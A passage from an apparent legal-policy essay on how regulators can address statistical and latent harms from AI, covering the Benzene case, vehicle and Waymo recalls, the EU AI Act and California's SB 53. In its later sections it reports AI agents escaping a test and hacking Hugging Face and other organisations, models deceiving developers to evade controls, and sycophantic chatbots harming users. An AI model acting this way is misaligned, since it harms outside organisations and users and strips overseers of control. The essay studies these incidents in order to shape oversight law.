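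OSHA had plenty of evidence about benzene exposures far above 10 ppm and very little about lower ones. Its only evidence of extra leukaemia at low exposure came from Dow Chemical, which had found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers when it expected 0.2. The three had apparently never worked with more than 9 ppm. But Dow's researchers did not regard this as proof, because the three had probably handled other carcinogens and nobody with much higher exposure had died of leukaemia. OSHA therefore relied on a general policy. It assumed that no amount of a carcinogen was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and then chose the lowest limit that companies could afford to meet.

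Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the main opinion, held that before lowering the limit, OSHA had to show that long-term exposure to 10 ppm more likely than not posed a "significant risk" to health. The statute authorised rules that were reasonably necessary for "safe" workplaces, and safe did not mean free of risk, since few people call driving or breathing city air unsafe. OSHA had not tried to show a significant risk, although the new limit would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars and reduced exposure for only about 35,000 workers.

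OSHA had to show only that a significant risk probably existed, whereas a tort plaintiff must show that someone was probably injured. A risk could be significant even if the chance of harm was far below 50%.

### One in a billion and one in a thousand

Stevens gave two examples to explain what he meant by a significant risk. If a drink of chlorinated water had a one in a billion chance of causing a fatal cancer, the risk clearly would not be significant. If regularly inhaling petrol vapour containing 2% benzene had a one in a thousand chance of killing someone, a reasonable person might well want to reduce that risk. He left the range in between to OSHA. He said the test was not "a mathematical straitjacket", so OSHA did not have to calculate exact odds and could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

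OSHA could perhaps have met this test with its opponents' own figures. An industry witness calculated that existing exposures would kill at most two of about 30,000 workers every six years. Over a 45-year career, that is 15 deaths, or one in 2,000. OSHA rejected the estimate as unreliable but offered none of its own. It later calculated a risk well above one in a thousand and brought back the 1 ppm limit in 1987, nine years after its first attempt.

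The same approach would make some statistical harms from AI much easier to deal with. In the earlier example, a chatbot causes 2,000 extra psychiatric cases a year among 100 million users, an average risk of one in 50,000 a year. If all the extra cases occur among 5 million heavy users, their risk is one in 2,500 a year, or about one in 500 over five years. An agency with suitable powers could plausibly call that risk significant without identifying any victim.

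Only two other justices joined the part of the opinion that contains these examples, but OSHA and the lower courts have followed it. Justice Thurgood Marshall, in dissent, thought the statute let OSHA act before scientists could measure the danger. A year later, in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), the court upheld OSHA's limits on cotton dust and held that the agency did not have to weigh their costs against their benefits.

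Stevens also suggested a cheaper measure for uncertain risks. OSHA could require employers to monitor exposure and offer medical tests even below the level it had shown to be dangerous, then use the results to check its assumptions. OSHA later did this for mills that press oil from cottonseed. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, the agency found too little evidence of a significant risk to limit dust in the mills, although every medical expert recommended health checks for the workers. A federal appeals court upheld compulsory checks in 1987. By analogy, an agency might be able to require developers to test their models and report the results even if it could not yet justify restricting any of them.

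### Foam insulation

In 1982 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) banned the use of urea-formaldehyde foam, which installers pumped into walls as insulation, in homes and schools. According to a digest in the Environmental Law Reporter, tests had found much more formaldehyde in houses with the foam than in houses without it, and residents had complained. The CPSC also relied on an experiment in which 103 of 240 rats developed nasal cancer after breathing high doses of formaldehyde. From this it estimated that the foam might cause up to 51 cancers per million people.

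In *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), the Fifth Circuit struck down the ban for lack of substantial evidence. The court objected that many of the houses in the CPSC's sample belonged to people who had complained, so they were probably worse than average. It also thought the rat experiment was too small to support such a precise estimate, since 20 more or fewer cancers would have changed it drastically. The criticism of the houses is fair, but the criticism of the rat experiment is harsh, because regulators rarely have better data on a suspected carcinogen and the CPSC had presented 51 as an upper figure. The CPSC asked for a rehearing, alleging several errors of fact and law, but the ban never came back.

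Evidence about AI is often weak because reports of harm come mainly from people who complain, and because developers test dangerous abilities on small groups in artificial conditions.

### How many broken wheels make a defect

Recalling a vehicle requires less proof. Federal law makes manufacturers notify owners and repair the vehicles free of charge if a defect creates an unreasonable risk of accidents or injuries. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall if the manufacturer refuses.

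The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975). Wheels had broken on some of GM's pickup trucks from the early 1960s, and GM had 2,361 unverified reports of these failures. GM admitted that the number was "significant", as the trial court noted in *United States v. General Motors Corporation*, but blamed owners for overloading their trucks.

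*United States v. General Motors Corp* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1987) summarises the appeals court's test. The government has to show only a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) number of failures, which need not be a large percentage of the vehicles. The manufacturer then has to prove that there is no defect. It can blame owners for misuse only if that misuse was unforeseeable, so a developer under a similar law could not easily blame teenagers for confiding in its chatbot.

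The government must also show that the defect makes the vehicle unreasonably dangerous, but it does not have to wait for injuries. In 1977 the D.C. Circuit held that the government should have won without a trial in a case about Cadillac steering parts that could snap. The same year it took a "commonsense" approach to GM carburettors that could start engine fires, and rejected GM's argument that the risk might be reasonable (D.C. Circuit). A defect that can make a driver lose control normally meets this test, even if few people have been hurt.

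GM won a later case, *United States v. General Motors* (D.C. Circuit, 1988), about its X-cars, whose rear wheels allegedly locked too early when drivers braked. The court contrasted the government's circumstantial evidence with earlier cases in which the record "abounded with broken wheels". A skid leaves no broken part to examine, and any car can skid.

A model's disposition is more like the skidding than the broken wheels, because a model that flatters users is behaving the way its training shaped it. But regulators could test a model more consistently by asking it the same question thousands of times and comparing its answers with another model's, whereas every skid happened on a different road with a different driver.

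### Waymo's driving software

NHTSA has already applied recall law to the dispositions of the software that drives Waymo's robotaxis. In September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around it near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation based on one media report, although there had been no crash or injury (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

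The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations by Waymo vehicles. Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had a software fix and would file a recall for it. Unlike a quiet software update, a recall puts the defect and the remedy on public record.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses. In August 2025 it changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, and the software in some cars then wrongly determined that they were blocking a school bus and should move. As with OpenAI's sycophancy update, a change meant to improve one thing made another worse. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations over about seven weeks, or roughly one for every 1.2 million miles, but it listed all 3,067 vehicles as defective because they ran the same software.

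Waymo filed four more recalls in 2026. The details below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

| Report dated | What the cars did | Vehicles | Known events | Remedy |
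|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Slowed but did not stop for deep water on faster roads | 3,791 | One, involving an empty car | Limits on where and when cars drive, pending a final fix |
| 2 July | Entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 | At least 13 | Software update |
| 19 November | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11, without collision or injury | No freeway driving, pending a fix |
| 19 November | Did not stay stopped for police directing traffic | 4,488 | One collision | Software update |

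The flood recall shows how little has to happen before a company recalls its vehicles. One empty car drove into water, and within three weeks Waymo had filed a recall for its whole driverless fleet. Nobody could have won personal injury damages over that event.

Recalls do not always fix the behaviour that prompted them. Every affected car had the construction-zone update by 29 June, yet Waymos entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA is now examining the school-bus fix as well, because most of the violations came after Waymo had installed it. An update can remove one cause of a fault and leave others. Retraining a sycophantic model could do the same, so a regulator would need to test the new version and not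 just accept that the developer had changed something.

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers. It still had to fix a particular dangerous behavior in those cars. Under a recall law, a chatbot developer could likewise expect to have to fix a particular dangerous behavior in its product, even if it pointed to the millions of people the product helps.

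These recalls are a limited precedent. Waymo filed them itself, so no court has decided whether the behaviour was a defect. It also owned every car, which made the repairs easy. The strongest action came from California, whose motor vehicle department can restrict where driverless cars operate. In November the department barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the company's driving there an "imminent hazard to public safety".

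NHTSA also requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. One such report, of a collision in January 2026, led to the NHTSA investigation *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). But NHTSA can order recalls only of vehicles and their equipment. The CPSC can order recalls of other consumer products, but its statute defines a product as an "article", and it is unclear whether that includes a chatbot.

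### Suing an agency that refuses to act

A state may be able to sue an agency that has the power to regulate a diffuse harm but refuses to. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), twelve states and several other parties challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. Nobody could trace a flood to a particular car, and the American transport sector produced only about 6% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions.

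The Supreme Court ruled against the agency, 5–4. It held that Massachusetts had standing because rising seas had already begun to cover its coastal land, and a rule that slowed the damage slightly would still help. The majority gave the state "special solicitude", partly because states, unlike independent countries, cannot freely set their own emission limits for new cars. It also held that greenhouse gases were air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, so the agency had to decide whether they endangered the public and could not refuse for unrelated policy reasons. The agency found in 2009 that they did, but the ruling could not guarantee that later governments would keep that finding, and the agency withdrew it in February 2026.

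A state could similarly ask a federal agency to write rules for AI models and sue if the agency refused. The state would have the best chance if it could show an existing loss, such as the cost of repairing computers that AI agents had hacked. Fear of a future pathogen is much less like an eroding coast, and in *United States v. Texas* (2023) the Supreme Court showed little interest in making it easier for states to sue. The state should also ask for a general rule, since courts rarely review an agency's decision not to pursue one company.

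The larger obstacle is that no federal statute specifies what an agency must do about dangerous frontier models, as the Clean Air Act did for dangerous pollution from cars.

### Old statutes

An agency might try to fill that gap by reading an old statute broadly. For forty years, federal judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that practice. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can still consider the agency's view. If the CPSC declared a chatbot to be an "article", a court could reject that reading.

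Under *Loper Bright*, agencies have more discretion when Congress has deliberately given them a choice, for instance by telling them to set "reasonable" limits. The decision did not change how courts review scientific evidence, so courts would still give an agency with clear power over AI some leeway in deciding whether a model is dangerous.

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear permission from Congress before it makes a decision of vast economic and political importance. The Supreme Court named the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), but Stevens had used similar reasoning in the Benzene case. He wrote that, without a "clear mandate", it was unreasonable to assume Congress had given OSHA such sweeping power over industry. In *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022), the court blocked an OSHA rule that would have required about 84 million workers to get a Covid vaccine or take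 weekly tests. The court reasoned that the virus was not mainly a workplace danger.

A federal rule that stopped companies worth trillions of dollars from releasing stronger models would almost certainly count as a major question. A narrower rule has a better chance. For example, the Food and Drug Administration could require tests for a chatbot sold to diagnose disease, because Congress has clearly put it in charge of medical devices. The Federal Trade Commission has broader power over unfair practices, but using it to halt model development would raise the same major-question objection.

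### Capability evaluations and the Benzene test

Suppose Congress let an agency restrict any model that posed a significant risk to public health, and the agency wanted to restrict one that could help a novice make a known pathogen, although nobody had used it that way.

If releasing the model added a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that killed 1% of Americans, each person's extra risk of death would be 1 in 100,000 a year. Over 45 years that is about 1 in 2,200, close to the industry witness's figure for benzene. The expected number of deaths would be 3,300 a year, compared with the witness's estimate of one every three years for benzene. Stevens's examples concern the odds for one person and do not settle how to count a danger to everyone at once. Even so, an agency would have a strong case for calling this risk significant.

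The regulator would have much more trouble proving the 1 in 1,000 risk. Suppose 100 people a year seriously try to make the pathogen, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of carrying out such an attack without the model, and the model doubles that chance. The extra risk is 1 in 1,000. If the chance without the model is only 1 in 10 million, the same doubling adds a risk of 1 in 100,000. A capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do or help people do, might provide evidence of the doubling, but it cannot show how many people will try or how often they would succeed without the model.

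Even the doubling is hard to measure. In an experiment that OpenAI published in January 2024, 100 biology experts and students answered questions about creating a biological threat, half of them with GPT-4's help. The model raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, and neither gain was statistically significant. Models have become far more capable since then, and in June 2026 OpenAI said one of its own could give novices meaningful help. But a regulator would still have to estimate how much a better score on written questions raises the chance of making a pathogen in a laboratory. A court as demanding as the one in *Gulf South* could reject that estimate, as that court rejected the estimate from rats.

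Other judges might accept a model evaluation as sufficient evidence. Justice Stevens allowed regulators to make cautious assumptions that had respectable scientific support, and a developer would find it hard to dismiss its own warning about its model. On present evidence, though, an evaluation alone would probably not prove a significant risk of an attack. It would be much better support for compulsory testing and reporting, like the health checks in the cottonseed mills.

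Hacking is easier to regulate because it has an accident record. An agency could cite evaluations alongside the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's alleged admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times. Under a law modelled on vehicle recalls, those events might already be enough to make the developer prove that its system was safe.

Congress could also put the burden of proof on developers from the start. Stevens noted that Congress had done so for some toxic substances, and drug companies must show that a new drug is safe and effective before they can sell it. If the same rule applied to frontier models, uncertainty about the odds of an attack would count against the developer. The AI-specific laws in Europe and California require less, mainly that developers assess and report certain risks.

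## The EU AI Act and California's SB 53: duties attached to the model

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) of 2025 impose duties on companies that develop very powerful AI models. A developer can break either law before its model has injured anyone, and officials can act without finding a victim. Both laws determine which models they cover mainly by how much computation was used to train them. But they define the danger differently, and only the European definition can include harm that builds up across many users.

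### Systemic risk in Europe

The AI Act requires little more than technical documentation and a copyright policy from developers of most general-purpose models. It reserves its strictest duties for models with "systemic risk". *AI Act Documents*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines this as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and be able to spread at scale through the products other companies build on the model.

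That definition is hard to apply to an untested model, so Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in the category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers). Prighter, a firm that represents AI companies in Europe, reproduces the article. A developer can try to show that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also add a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists.

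Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, including by having testers try to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay and protect the model and the computers that hold it from attack.

A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to results such as a death, serious harm to someone's health or serious damage to property. The duty to report these incidents does little about statistical harm, because a developer cannot report an extra breakdown that nobody can distinguish from those that would have happened anyway. The duty to assess risk is more useful, since a developer can estimate how many breakdowns a model might add without knowing who will have them.

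### The Code of Practice

The Act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice, which dates from 10 July 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show that it complies in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

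Signatories to that chapter must always examine four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and the harmful manipulation of people on a large scale. They must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code gives public mental health as an example of an area to consider. It tells them to consider a model's "propensities" as well as its capabilities, including any tendency to deceive. Earlier sections called these propensities "dispositions". A European regulator can therefore ask about a disposition directly, whereas Megan Garcia had to present one as a defect in an app.

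The Code also requires a developer to file a first report within two days of learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and require access to it, order a company to correct a problem, and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore owe €1.2 billion.

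The Commission can also take a model off the market. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). If a model runs on its developer's servers, a recall would mean cutting off European users. It would achieve much less if people have already downloaded the model's weights.

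Any person or company can complain to the AI Office about a suspected breach, as 高 notes. A complainant does not need standing in the American sense, so the Chicago resident who feared a pathogen could have complained if she had lived in Cologne, but she could not have forced the office to act.

So far, the AI Office's steps have been requests for information. Mätzler dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mills (2026) counts more than 30 recipients in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* but gives the date as 1 September. Mätzler is the better source for the date because his firm represents developers in dealings with the office.

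In October the Commission disclosed that it had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, reports that the AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The questions cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined anyone or recalled a model.

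### Models that nobody has released

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers those incidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models during a test, and the Act does not apply to models a company uses only for research before putting them on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains.

The Commission's better answer is that OpenAI sells other models in Europe and must keep assessing the risks they pose. If the company could not contain its agents in July, regulators have good reason to ask how it tests and monitors the models it sells. The AI Office could then ask about the escape without treating the experimental model as a product. The Commission could also argue that the research exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions" and that the agents reached real websites. But the Act defines that phrase as testing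 a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody intended these agents to leave the laboratory.

高 reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the Act through the legislature, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. The attack happened three weeks before the Commission's powers began, so the AI Office had few means of finding out sooner. It might have the same trouble learning of future incidents if developers are right that the Act doesn't cover escapes during research.

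### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier models", which took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties fall on large developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. According to CalMatters, the framework must cover the use of national and international standards and industry best practices. Before releasing a new frontier model, the developer must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessment.

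A developer covered by SB 53 must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. This gives California clearer authority over unreleased models than the EU has, but the law exempts the summaries from public disclosure.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

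- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if the developer was running a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

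Only the last of these can happen without hurting anyone.

SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers or violations. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the danger must come from a catastrophic risk. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports criticism of late amendments that narrowed the group. The final law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can sue a developer that retaliates against them and seek an injunction. An engineer on another team who noticed a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations but may not protect a warning about a lawful practice.

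Only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaches of the safety and reporting duties, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in that much in about 13 minutes. Penalties for several violations could add up, but the law has no fine comparable to 3% of turnover, and it gives no official the power to stop a release.

California does not appear to have brought an enforcement case under SB 53 by early December 2026. In September a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released its Astra models. The group said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The state's November suit against OpenAI similarly alleges that the company ignored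 its own safety framework, but it relies on the state's nuisance and unfair competition laws. Those laws offer the state more than SB 53 does because a judge can use them to order changes.

### A single incident

Nearly every duty in SB 53 depends on its definition of catastrophic risk. Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". In that incident, the model must do one of three things:

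- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Goodwin (2025), another law firm, adds that the definition leaves out risks from information the public can already get.

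A model that can help a novice make a pathogen fits this definition well. The law therefore covers the kind of latent risk that almost every private plaintiff in earlier sections sued over and lost. The developer must assess that risk even if nobody has tried to misuse the model.

Scattered and statistical harms fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. In the earlier example, a chatbot causes 2,000 extra cases of a serious psychiatric condition a year, 40 times the law's threshold of 50 people. But the cases arise from millions of separate conversations rather than a single incident, and encouraging a delusion is not one of the three kinds of conduct the definition covers. The shopping assistant's three-dollar overcharges would be excluded for the same reasons, even if they cost 400 million users a total of $1.2 billion.

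Fraud by AI agents comes closer to being covered, because theft by deception is on the list. Dean Ball's example of 10,000 frauds in a day would reach $1 billion if the average loss were $100,000. The state could argue that frauds by one group of agents on one day are a single incident. That argument would be much weaker if the agents took the same total in small amounts over a year.

The European definition refers to "reach" and to harm spread "at scale", which describes a disposition shared by every copy of a model. It sets no minimum number of deaths and does not use the words "single incident". A regulator could plausibly treat 2,000 extra psychiatric cases as a negative effect on public health.

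Systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, so a developer could reasonably object that flattery doesn't qualify, since weak models flatter people too. The Commission could reply that an advanced model's flattery does more damage because the model is more persuasive and remembers more about its user. But it would need evidence for that, and the experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues don't provide it, because they compared flattering chatbots with franker ones, not strong models with weak ones.

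The AI Office can fine a developer or make it change a model, but even a successful case would bring patients no money. They would have to claim compensation under other laws, such as the Product Liability Directive, where a breach of a mandatory safety rule can help them prove a defect.

### How each law counts computation

A law whose coverage is defined only by training computation can miss a capable model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which puts them below SB 53's threshold. One company's records do not show how many of its competitors' models also fall below it.

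How training compute is counted could matter for models near the threshold. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, even when the developer starts from an older model. A company therefore cannot restart the count by renaming an updated model. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's figure also includes reinforcement learning, so the company did not reach a low number by leaving out the later stages.

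The AI Act counts the same stages, but its recitals also mention the computation used to generate synthetic training data. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations for the first stage of training, 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 to generate data. The total under the AI Act is 1.1 × 10^26. SB 53 does not mention generated data, so the developer could report 9 × 10^25 in California and fall below that law's threshold of 10^26.

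The gap may be smaller than Anthropic's statement suggests. A reply to backslashN points out that Anthropic said "most", so its largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still exceed 10^26. If they do, SB 53 covers the company's most capable models, and Anthropic must publish a framework for them.

But better training methods will widen the gap. Suppose a model takes 10^26 operations to train today. If the computation needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, an equally capable model would take fewer than 10^25 in a little over two years, which is below the European threshold too. Recital 111 of the AI Act calls for the threshold to change with technology and for benchmarks to supplement it. The European Commission can change the threshold itself. In California, a state department will recommend updates each year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

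When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the bill's training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs a starting point, and since June 2026 it has proposed a threshold of 10^25, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because he believes it trains models more efficiently. He also wants regulators to consider what a model can do.

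A test of capability would be more accurate but harder to use as a legal trigger. A developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will take before it starts, but can measure capability only by testing the result, and a company that wanted to avoid regulation could do those tests poorly. OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan points out that this ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as coding and solving science problems. The EU presumes risk from computation and lets officials add smaller models. This seems the most practical of these approaches, as long as officials use that power.

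### Why California's law missed the Hugging Face attack

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. McCandlish attributes the gap to relying on the 10^26 figure alone. But even if the models had exceeded that figure, OpenAI might not have had to report the attack, because the agents injured nobody and there is no sign that the damage came near $1 billion.

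That leaves deception of the developer. The agents escaped during a test, but apparently not one designed to make them escape, so the exception for such tests might not have applied. The state would still have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that increased catastrophic risk. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would therefore fix only part of the problem, and legislators would also need to require reports of escapes that hurt nobody.

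OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Tighter rules would also bind OpenAI's rivals, so the request does not prove that the company's views have changed. But the request makes it harder for the industry to argue that stricter requirements would be unreasonable.

### SB 1047 and the RAISE Act

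State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had already written a stronger bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent disasters, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. It would also have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, after eight of California's members of Congress opposed it.

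Newsom warned in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest models could create a "false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold. Pho reports that Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the earlier bill.

SB 1047 might well have missed the Hugging Face attack if the models had used too little computation to be covered. It would have done better with large enough models, because its reporting rule applied to any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, such as a model acting on its own or a failure of the developer's controls, even if nobody was hurt.

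New York's RAISE Act was weakened in a similar way. The version passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered some smaller models trained on the outputs of a larger one, which would have closed part of the gap in computation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators bring it closer to SB 53. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes how California's bill had lost its liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

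| | AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | SB 1047 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million |
| Danger covered | Systemic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Close to SB 53 | Mass casualties, $500 million in damage from certain acts, or comparable harm |
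| Deadline for a first incident report | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% |
| Power to stop a release | Commission | None | None | Court, at the attorney general's request |

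New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Illinois also has a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of the three gives an injured user a right to sue.

### Anthropic's federal bill and the White House Accord

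In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that, under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates complained that the bill was weaker than the main one before Congress and that it would not require outside evaluators to have a licence.

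The word "imminent" would cause the same problem here as it does in the law of standing. In the earlier example of a model that adds an expected 3,300 deaths a year from a pathogen attack, no particular attack is about to happen, so a judge could find the danger grave but not imminent. By the time the government had evidence of a plot, copies of the model might be widely available. Requiring a "substantial" risk instead, with a lower probability threshold for worse disasters, would suit latent capabilities better.

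There is a case for involving a judge, because an order to withdraw a model could cost a company billions and an official might issue one for political reasons. A court can review the order quickly after the government issues it. In the EU, for example, a developer can challenge the Commission before the EU's courts.

A rival proposal from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Mills reports that it would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At the maximum rate, a developer that ignored the board would owe $1 million after four days, equal to SB 53's maximum for one violation, and about $91 million after a year.

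For now the main federal measure is voluntary. As of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX were parties to the commitments behind the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so auditors who start on time will at first have no common standard to apply.

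The accord contains no sanctions, but a company that falsely told customers an independent auditor had checked its controls could face a deception claim. Legal action against a company that quietly left the accord would be much harder.

### Federal preemption

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law, either because Congress says so expressly or because a court finds that the two conflict. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and the accord's voluntary promises do not preempt state law.

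The existing state laws on frontier AI resemble one another, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, credits SB 53 with inspiring those in New York and Illinois. This similarity weakens the usual argument for preemption, that fifty different laws would burden developers and give large states control over a national industry, though the argument still has some force. The Constitution also leaves states considerable room to regulate. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised nearly all of the pigs.

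The wording of a federal law could matter more than whether that law replaces SB 53. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal statute blocked a patient's state-law claims over a heart catheter, because regulators had approved the device and the statute barred states from imposing different requirements. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a woman who had lost an arm sue a drug company, because the drug law had no such clause and the company could have strengthened its warning.

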